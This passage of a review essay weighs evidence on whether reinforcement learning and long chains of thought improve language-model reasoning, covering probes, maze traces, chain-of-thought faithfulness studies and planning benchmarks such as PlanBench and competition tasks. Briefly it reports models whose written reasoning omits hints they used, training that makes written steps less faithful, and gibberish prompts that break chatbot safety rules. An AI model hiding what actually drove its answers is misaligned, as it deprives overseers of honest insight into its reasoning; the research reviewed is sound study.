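The result is strong evidence that the base models could already carry out the individual steps. But the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step came next, so the combined system had access to much of what the reasoning model had learned in training. The experiment doesn't show that a base model can decide on its own when to check a result or give up on an approach, which is a large part of solving a hard problem. Some of the reasoning models were made by distillation, so the findings aren't specifically about RLVR. Some of the recovered accuracy could also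 be recall if a base model had memorised part of MATH500, as Qwen's apparently have.

### Looking for change inside the model

Venhoff et al. compared models before and after training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* follows one model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, through 13 saved versions from its RLVR training to test whether its internal representation of mistakes improves as its answers do.

The researchers took GSM8K problems that the model had solved and put a mistake into an early step, such as by adding 3 to a number or swapping one operation for another. The model then continued from the mistake. At several points in the solution, they recorded the model's activations and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish corrupted solutions from clean ones. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random corrupted solution above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than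 guessing and 1 is perfect.

For the added 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout training, with no clear trend, and other mistakes gave similarly flat results. A second probe tested whether early versions of the model could be distinguished from late ones. It scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer but close to chance at the intermediate steps. The researchers conclude that RLVR changed the model's output without changing how it reasons.

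The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A probe can show that a model contains information about a mistake, but not whether the model uses it. The model could also learn to choose better steps without changing how it represents this kind of arithmetic mistake. In a later check with more data, the probe averaged 0.983 at the sixth layer, which left almost no room to detect an improvement there.

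The training itself had little effect either. Single-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, though the earliest version tested had already had 200 steps of RLVR, so the study couldn't detect any change before then. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128. The researchers take this as proof that the knowledge was there from the start, but without testing a version from before RLVR, they can't show what the model knew then. The study is good evidence that one small model's representation of planted arithmetic errors stayed stable during the later part of its training. It provides little evidence about larger models, harder problems or other parts of reasoning.

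### Controls for a claim of gain

A rise in one Qwen model's MATH500 score is now weak evidence that a training method improves reasoning. Researchers need problems newer than the model's training data to rule out recall, though even these can follow familiar patterns. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still does well when only the numbers in a known problem change, but it often stops using code when the story around the problem changes.

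Testing several model families shows whether a gain depends on one developer's data. Two sizes of Qwen count as one family because they probably learned from much the same text. The original model also needs to be tested with its best prompt and answer format, or training may be credited with a gain that a better prompt would have produced.

A run with random rewards shows how much of the gain requires correct feedback. Researchers have to repeat it with different random seeds, since Mao's results varied between seeds. If correct rewards do much better than random ones, the model has used the information in them, but perhaps only to make answers it could already produce more likely. To show a gain in coverage, researchers still have to compare how many problems the models solve at least once in many attempts.

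Some of the evidence for composition does well by these standards. Yuan and Sun each used invented tasks, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions, but each study relied mainly on one model family. Wang used invented tasks with three model families, which makes it less likely that the gains came from a peculiarity of Qwen's training data.

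## Whether the written reasoning steps do the work

RLVR rewards a model's final answer and not its chain of thought, yet the trained model writes chains that read like a person working through a problem. A chain is poor evidence that the model reasons if the model didn't get its answer by following those steps, though most readers assume it did.

### The pattern-completer argument

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue against this assumption in *Position* and ask researchers to stop calling these texts "reasoning" or "thinking". They argue that because the reward ignores the chain, nothing in the training checks that one step follows from another. In their account, the chains look like reasoning because pre-training text contains many examples of people working through problems, including their hesitations. A model that continues text plausibly will therefore write "hmm" and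 "wait" whether or not it has anything like doubt. They accept that writing the chain improves the answers, but see no evidence that valid steps cause the improvement.

They suggest another cause, which they call speculative. For any problem, there may be some text that makes a correct answer more likely when added to the prompt, and training may teach the model to write such text itself. The text wouldn't have to mean anything to a person. Apparent gibberish can affect a model's output, for example by making a chatbot break its safety rules.

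Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that the chain need not mean what it appears to mean, which is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They exclude requests to tools, which an outside program has to interpret, and they don't object to research into how the chain helps the model. They advise trusting an independent check of the answer instead of the chain. In a study they cite, showing people the chain made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

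Experiments can test two of the premises: that a model can answer correctly without correct steps, and that rewarding its answers doesn't make the steps correct. Other researchers have added that chains of reasoning fail when a problem differs from those in the training data.

### Training on the wrong working

Reasoning written in ordinary English is hard to check, because people can disagree about what a sentence like "let's try the other case" commits the model to. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and a standard search algorithm called A*. At each step, A* searches onward from the square with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. It can print a line each time it adds a square to its list of candidates or finishes with one. A program can replay these lines and find any mistake.

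The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned to write only the path, while others learned to write the A* trace and then the path. A third group learned from "swapped" data, which paired each maze and its correct path with the trace of a different maze. The table gives the share of 1,000 test mazes for which each model wrote a legal path to the goal.

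| Training mazes | Text before the path | Mazes without loops | Scattered walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct trace | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped trace | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Correct trace | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Scattered walls | Swapped trace | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They described a search through a different maze, then gave the right path through the one they were asked to solve. So the meaning of the trace can't explain the rise in accuracy from 10% to 83%. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy was lower than with either all-correct or all-swapped traces. They concluded that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one.

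The experiment doesn't show how the swapped models find the path. The mazes are new, and the text contains nothing useful about them, so the network must work out the route in its internal activations. The irrelevant trace may help by allowing more computation, since the network runs once for every token and later runs can use the results of earlier ones. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman reported in 2024 that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can learn to use a row of meaningless dots in this way. Formatting errors may also account for some of the difference in accuracy, since the models trained on correct traces garbled the format in about a third of their answers, compared with 10% or fewer for the swapped models.

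The result is much weaker for a model already trained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the traces written as English sentences. On mazes with long corridors, it scored 78.2% after training on paths alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. Across five types of maze, correct traces did best on four, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four. Compared with training on paths alone, which is the proper comparison, correct steps usually helped and irrelevant ones usually did harm. The researchers still consider this largely consistent with their main result, because the swapped version far outperformed the original model, which solved about 1% of the mazes without loops.

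Other experiments on pre-trained models support Kambhampati's view. When his group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, training on incorrect traces followed by correct answers worked better than training on correct traces. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite work in which a model improved at mathematics and coding after training on a stronger model's solutions, even though most of the mathematical operations in those solutions were wrong. These results suggest that a model can benefit from intermediate text even when its steps are invalid, though validity may still matter in some cases.

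### What rewarding the answer does to the steps

Rewarding correct answers also favours sound chains of reasoning when, as Wen and colleagues assume, sound chains reach the correct answer more often than flawed ones. The premise that nothing ties the chain to valid inference is therefore too strong. But the maze experiments show that rewarding correct answers doesn't always make the steps more valid.

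Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models with GRPO for 140 steps. The accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of mazes without loops rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace rose from 97.1% to 98.2%. The equivalent model for scattered walls improved in accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but its share of correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The swapped model for mazes without loops reached 99.5% accuracy and still wrote no valid traces.

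The standard for validity is strict, because one mistake anywhere makes the whole trace invalid. If a trace has 600 operations and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, only about 55% of its traces will be valid. The mistake that increased most under GRPO was finishing with a square that the model had never listed as a candidate. The model may have jumped to an irrelevant part of the maze, or only left out a line in an otherwise sensible search. Even so, reinforcement learning can make answers much better while making the written steps a less reliable record of a known procedure.

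### Whether longer chains mean harder problems

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether a longer chain means that the model is thinking harder, as people often assume. They compared the length of each model's trace with the length of the trace A* would need. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the ordinary correlation across all types of maze was 0.008, which is practically zero. They also gave it 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where the path is easy to find. It solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

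On the kind of maze it had trained on, however, ranking the problems by trace length gave almost the same order for the model as for A*, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The relationship disappeared only on unfamiliar mazes. The model solved essentially none of these in that comparison, so their traces show how long it runs when it fails, not how much work it needs to succeed. The finding therefore supports a limited warning that a long chain may mean that a problem is hard or only that it is unfamiliar to the model. The matter is in dispute for large reasoning models. A 2025 article in *PNAS* argued that the effort of thinking, measured by chain length, is similar in these models and in people, but two replies in the same journal have challenged it.

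### Failure outside the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chains of thought reproduce patterns from the training data and break down on problems that differ from it. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Every example applied two operations in a row and showed the string produced by the first.

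The models scored 100% on combinations they had seen in training. But a model trained on three of the four possible combinations got only 0.01% right on the fourth, which was moving a letter twice. It always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong answer, apparently because it fell back on the nearest combination it knew. A model trained on the two different operations in one order and tested on the other order always got the intermediate string wrong and the answer right, because the order doesn't affect the result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

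Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With no overlap, the theorem's upper bound on the average error is about 2B, which every model satisfies because the error can never exceed B. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a model will fail on new combinations.

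The experiments are better evidence, although the models' training was very limited. Training on only two operations and three combinations does little to teach a model that the operations are parts it can rearrange. Yuan's model learned to combine functions it had never practised together, but it knew 25 of them and trained by reinforcement learning, while Zhao's models learned only by imitation. Zhao's models also recovered quickly when new combinations made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, which could mean that they needed to see the exact pattern or that they had already learned nearly everything required. Llama and Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same narrow letter tasks, so the weakness isn't confined to tiny models, at least on those tasks.

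### Interfering with the steps

A more direct test is to change the chain and see what happens to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) did this for long multiplication and dynamic programming, a way of solving a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Removing everything but the numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy. Replacing each intermediate number with a single token unreadable to people also worked. This improved accuracy on five-digit multiplication, though it did worse when the stored numbers were larger. When the researchers altered a stored number, the later steps and the answer changed to match, so the model was using the stored numbers to reach its answer.

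Results for general questions are more mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues in which corrupting or removing steps often left the answer unchanged. This is unsurprising when a question is easy enough to answer without written steps. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues had a reasoning model repeatedly rewrite single sentences of its chain and continue from there. Most sentences had little effect on the answer, but a few, typically ones that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step, had a strong effect.

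A chain of thought can influence the answer and still leave out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into the prompt and examined cases where the model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim that the style of the chain matters. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, they say they think reasoning models improve their answers by simulating a debate among several points of view. They collected answers to 8,262 problems from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and ordinary chat models, and used another language model to look for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering a question or objecting to an earlier idea. After they adjusted for length, R1's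 chains were 34.5 percentage points more likely than those of DeepSeek's chat model to contain questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of perspective.

To test for cause and effect, they used a smaller Llama model distilled from R1. They found a direction in its activations associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it at every token, much as Venhoff's team steered base models. Accuracy on 1,024 Countdown problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model checked its results about six more times per problem.

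Kambhampati and colleagues reply that studies of this kind are often qualitative and don't connect the chain's content to the result. That is a fair objection to counting debates in R1's chains, but it doesn't refute the steering experiment, where an intervention doubled accuracy. The experiment also has weaknesses. Trying many combinations and checking each one is a good way to solve Countdown problems, so any change that makes a model keep trying should help. The measured habits, such as checking and backtracking, accounted for less than a quarter of the effect in the researchers' own statistical model. And when they weakened the same direction, all four conversational behaviours became less common, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%. If simulated debate were the main cause of the model's accuracy, suppressing it should have lowered accuracy more.

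Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on either dialogues or single-voice solutions to the same problems, then trained both with reinforcement learning on Countdown. After 40 steps, the Qwen model fine-tuned on dialogues reached about 38%, and the one fine-tuned on single-voice solutions reached 28%. The corresponding Llama models reached 40% and 18% after 150 steps. The form of the chain therefore affected learning, but a Qwen model without either kind of fine-tuning eventually caught up. Kambhampati's account would also predict that the form can help. Neither experiment tested whether the objections and corrections in the chain were true.

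### What "it only predicts the next token" leaves open

*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes interpreting these results by treating the written steps as a record of a computation's state. The network starts afresh for each token and needs to carry forward only the text so far. The English meaning a reader finds in that text may or may not match what the network uses it for. Similarly, a cook might keep count of cups of flour by moving a spoon from one side of the bowl to the other after each cup, but nobody could learn the spoon's purpose by examining it.

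An unfaithful chain of thought, one that misdescribes how the model reached its answer, doesn't show that no reasoning took place. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. That explanation was wrong, but the model had calculated the answer by a method that works.

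The same research found that a model could perform several steps of inference internally, without writing a chain of thought. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also planned ahead when writing rhyming verse. It activated features for a possible rhyme, "rabbit", before starting the line, and when the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit". These are short inferences in one model that was not trained to write long chains, and the researchers said their methods satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the results show that a model can prepare for later tokens even though it outputs one at a time.

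The common remark that a language model "only predicts the next token" describes its output correctly but explains little about how it chooses that output. A chess program also produces only its next move, however many moves ahead it has searched. To predict the token after "4,817 + 2,956 =" in a text it has never seen, a model has to do something equivalent to addition. After RLVR, even the word "predicts" is misleading, because this training reinforces tokens that lead to a reward rather than tokens that a human author would have written next.

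A language model can't erase a token it has written, only write a correction after it. It also does a fixed amount of computation per token. A network with 60 layers can carry out at most 60 stages of computation in sequence before it has to write something, while 1,000 tokens of working allow up to 60,000. In a long calculation whose steps depend on one another, the model must therefore use the text to carry intermediate results. The written steps are probably necessary for such problems, although they may be in a code that only looks like an explanation.

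## Planning on formally checked tasks

A program can fully check a plan of any length, regardless of what the model wrote before it. Researchers can also generate new planning tasks of any size and rename everything in them without changing the problem. Planning has therefore become one of the main tests of whether language models reason, and the answer has changed a great deal since 2023.

### What a planning task contains

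A planning task has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Researchers usually write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file defines the actions for a whole domain, such as Blocksworld, and another gives the objects, initial state and goal of a single task. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which describe what it changes. In Blocksworld, a single hand moves the blocks:

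| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y |

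Suppose block C is on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is to get A on B and B on C. Six actions achieve it: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A solver that first puts A on B has to take A off again before it can move B, so it needs ten actions. Both plans are valid, and satisficing planning accepts either one, while optimal planning accepts only the six-action plan.

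A validator checks a plan by simulating it from the initial state. For each action, it confirms that the preconditions hold and then applies the effects. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds. A plan that began by picking up A would fail immediately, because C is on top of it. Validation takes one pass through the plan, but finding a plan can be far harder. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of 20 actions. A validator also checks only the plan it is given, so it can't determine whether an unsolved task is impossible.

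Disguising the names in a planning problem makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches through possible states. If a language model does worse on the renamed version, it must have been getting some help from the original names. That doesn't prove the model only matched patterns, since a person would also find the renamed version harder to follow.

### PlanBench, 2022 to 2024

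Kambhampati's group introduced the PlanBench benchmark in 2022 and kept testing new models on 600 of its Blocksworld tasks, which have 3 to 5 blocks and need 2 to 16 actions. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati published *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* in September 2024, the best ordinary language model was Llama 3.1 405B, which solved 62.6% of the tasks. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 210 (35%) without a worked example.

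No ordinary model reached 5% on the version with misleading words, where "unstack" becomes "feast". GPT-4 solved 1 of the 600 tasks, or 26 with a worked example. When the prompt also included a translation of the misleading words, it solved 10%. GPT-4 could translate between vocabularies well, so it should have been able to turn each task back into ordinary Blocksworld and solve about a third. This was strong evidence at the time that the model's success depended on familiar wording.

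OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did far better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of those with misleading words. In case o1 had seen the misleading words in training, the researchers made another version with random strings, and o1 still solved 37.3%. They changed the prompt format at the same time, so the new names may not account for all of the drop. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar fall in Logistics, a parcel delivery domain, from 94% to 52%.

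Even Kambhampati's group, which had long described language models as approximate retrievers, wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner". But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks that needed 20 to 40 actions, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. The researchers also made 100 tasks impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model recognised 27 as impossible, gave an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full but wrong plan for the other 54. When tasks used random names, it declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

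Running o1-preview was also expensive, at about $42 per hundred tasks compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

### Language models against competition-winning planners

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and can need more than 1,000 actions. The first version of their study appeared in November 2025, and the 2026 revision added newer models.

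Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL, a standard validator, checked every plan, and the researchers accepted any valid one. They also ran three classical planners, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They then repeated the whole test with random strings in place of all the names.

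| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition, so a general-purpose language model did slightly better than the best specialised programs in the test. With random names, the model solved only three fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu. Several of the models' plans exceeded 200 actions, and one by GPT-5 for running a lift had 1,729.

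The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Recognised by Gemini when disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Floortile (painting a floor with robots) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
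| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (collecting samples on another planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |

On tasks with ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Scorpion Maidu in four domains and worse in the other four. Its biggest leads were in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. Knowing in advance which of the three planners was best in each domain, and using that one, would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini solved.

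Blocksworld is also easier than its long plans suggest if any valid plan is accepted. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This always works, so the difficulty is keeping track of hundreds of blocks without a mistake. Sokoban needs more foresight, because the player can't pull a box back after pushing it into a corner. Gemini solved 15 of the Sokoban tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

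### Whether the disguise worked

Even with random names, Gemini often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their rules in its visible reasoning, so it could have drawn on what it had read about them. It never named the other four domains, yet it solved 134 of their tasks with random names and 141 with ordinary ones, a much smaller drop than we would expect if recognition explained its success. It also solved seven fewer tasks with random names across the domains it did recognise, so recognition seems to have given it little protection against the renaming.

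These differences are small and could be partly luck, since each model had only one attempt per task. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport tasks after the names were disguised, though the disguise is unlikely to have helped. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), who tested Gemini 3 Pro in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, note that Google's public interface shows only a summary of the model's reasoning. Gemini might therefore have recognised a domain without the researchers seeing it.

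Other models depended much more on the names. DeepSeek-R1's total fell by 41%, and the number of Blocksworld tasks it solved fell from 19 to 3. GPT-5's total fell by 26%, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, and this extra reasoning may have partly made up for the missing names.

A classical planner typically solves a task in seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory just to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate the difference in energy and time at several orders of magnitude. For a company that already has its problem written in PDDL, a classical planner is still the sensible choice.

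### How much credit reinforcement learning deserves

GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the difference is "likely" due to GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning, but they didn't test this explanation. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the two models for outsiders to know how else they differ. GPT-5 may have had better pre-training data or a different design, and it writes a long chain of thought before answering, which GPT-4.1 does not. Gemini 3 Pro solved 72 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both are reasoning models, so the introduction of reasoning training can't explain that gain.

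Planning can also improve without reinforcement learning. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), a fairly small model learned through supervised fine-tuning to abandon a failed approach and return to an earlier step. Its success rate on Blocksworld tasks was 13 percentage points higher than that of a model fine-tuned only on correct solutions.

A single attempt per task also can't measure coverage. GPT-4.1 might have solved many more tasks given hundreds of attempts at each. This seems unlikely for plans of several hundred actions, but nobody has checked. A fairer comparison would give the same amount of computation to two models with the same pre-training.

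### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple researchers had come closer to this in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. R1 and V3 share a base model and differ only in post-training, but that included supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. The two versions of Claude are the same model with a setting switched on or off, so comparing them shows what a long chain of thought contributes, but not what training contributes.

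The models solved four puzzles whose size the researchers could vary:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding or jumping forward. With n of each colour, this takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
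- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
- Blocks World is the familiar restacking task.

The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and checked every move with a simulator. To make the comparison fair, they also measured pass@k with the same total number of tokens for both models in a pair. A non-thinking model could then make many short attempts with the tokens a thinking model used for one long attempt.

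On the smallest puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models were clearly ahead. On the largest, both kinds scored close to zero.

The results on medium-sized puzzles are relevant to the dispute over sharpening. On MATH500, the non-thinking models caught up with the thinking models when they had the same token budget, much as Yue's base models had caught up. On medium-sized puzzles they did not, so many short attempts couldn't replace one long one. Reinforcement learning may have taught the thinking models something new here, but a simpler explanation is that long puzzles need a lot of written working, and brief answers leave no room for it.

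The collapse on large puzzles got most of the attention. For the Tower of Hanoi, it began at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine. Near this point, the thinking models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

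### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The reply that became well known fastest was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Lawsen (2025) wrote largely with the help of the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the Apple researchers had mistakenly included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. They later limited their analysis to five pairs or fewer, and replied that the models they tested had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the solution for three pairs takes only 11 crossings.

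Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the token limit. But he acknowledged that the collapse came well before that, at seven to nine disks. He suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, and cited an answer that broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

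Models shortening their answers may explain some failures, but probably not most of them. Shojaee and colleagues found that in Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. A model that only shortened its answer would leave the list of moves incomplete, not make an illegal move early on.

Accumulating small errors could also cause a collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, but the nine-disk puzzle less than 1% of the time.

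However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. A first mistake at around move 40 suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but it was nearly perfect. It also sometimes failed before move 50 on the 12-disk puzzle, even though it got through more than 100 moves on the 10-disk one. So the models seem to have made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles, which is a real weakness, but a milder one than "collapse" suggests.

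Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so their success is weak evidence that they could have devised the method themselves. Shojaee and colleagues reject such tests for this reason, comparing them to letting a student use software in an integration exam.

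Their own experiment with the algorithm supports part of Lawsen's argument. If models fail at the same problem size whether or not they are given the algorithm, they probably struggle more with carrying out the steps than with working out what the steps should be. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes failures on long tasks of this kind to execution more than planning, which helps explain why scaffolds that handle one small step at a time do well on them.

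### What later tests found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and fixed the disputed points. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The output limit no longer mattered, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Splitting the task may also have made it harder, since each request began from an unfamiliar position mid-puzzle. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

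River Crossing gave the opposite result. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

A boat for four makes River Crossing simple. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. Actors always stay with their agents, so they can't break the rules. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings, all of the same two kinds. The result refutes the idea that reasoning models can't produce more than a few correct moves in the puzzle, but it is weak evidence about their ability to search for a solution. The five-pair puzzle is a better test of that, and the model often failed it. The tests used one model and ten trials per setting, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

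Models also vary greatly in how far they can go without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could carry out in one answer. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that wrote no chain of thought managed a few. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that most open models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely at six or more. A failure at eight disks in 2025 therefore doesn't establish a fixed limit on what such models can learn.

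### Shortest plans

Corrêa's test accepted any valid plan, however wasteful. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. They used Blocksworld tasks in which the model has to dig certain target blocks out of tall towers and stack them in a given order. In the main tests, each target is in a different tower. This makes the length of the shortest plan easy to calculate:

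shortest plan = 2 × (total number of blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

Each block in the way takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Each target block except the lowest then takes two more. In one example, the goal is to put one block on another, with seven blocks on top of the first and three on the second. The shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

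The researchers also rewrote the tasks as abstract networks of linked points, so that nothing in the text suggested blocks or towers. They report that the length of Gemini's plans tracked the shortest possible length with "near-perfect precision" in both versions, on tasks where LAMA failed or gave longer plans. Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, and the researchers take this as evidence that it worked through the problem step by step.

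The paper's figures don't support such a strong claim. In the tests with many target blocks, Gemini produced a valid plan for about 58% of the tasks but an optimal one for only 21%, so nearly two thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary. When each tower contained two targets, which made the order of clearing matter more, it still solved about 58%, but only 10% optimally. Its valid plans in this version were typically 25–35% too long.

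The main tests were also unusually easy for a solver that detects their structure. Because each target has its own tower, clearing one never interferes with clearing another, and the obvious method gives the shortest plan. Finding a shortest plan for Blocksworld in general is much harder. The classical planners had only 60 seconds per task, compared with the 30 minutes Corrêa allowed, so their failures are weak evidence of what they could do with more time. The study still shows that Gemini can solve large tasks without the usual vocabulary, though in the tests with many targets it began to fail earlier on the abstract version.

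### Structure and vocabulary

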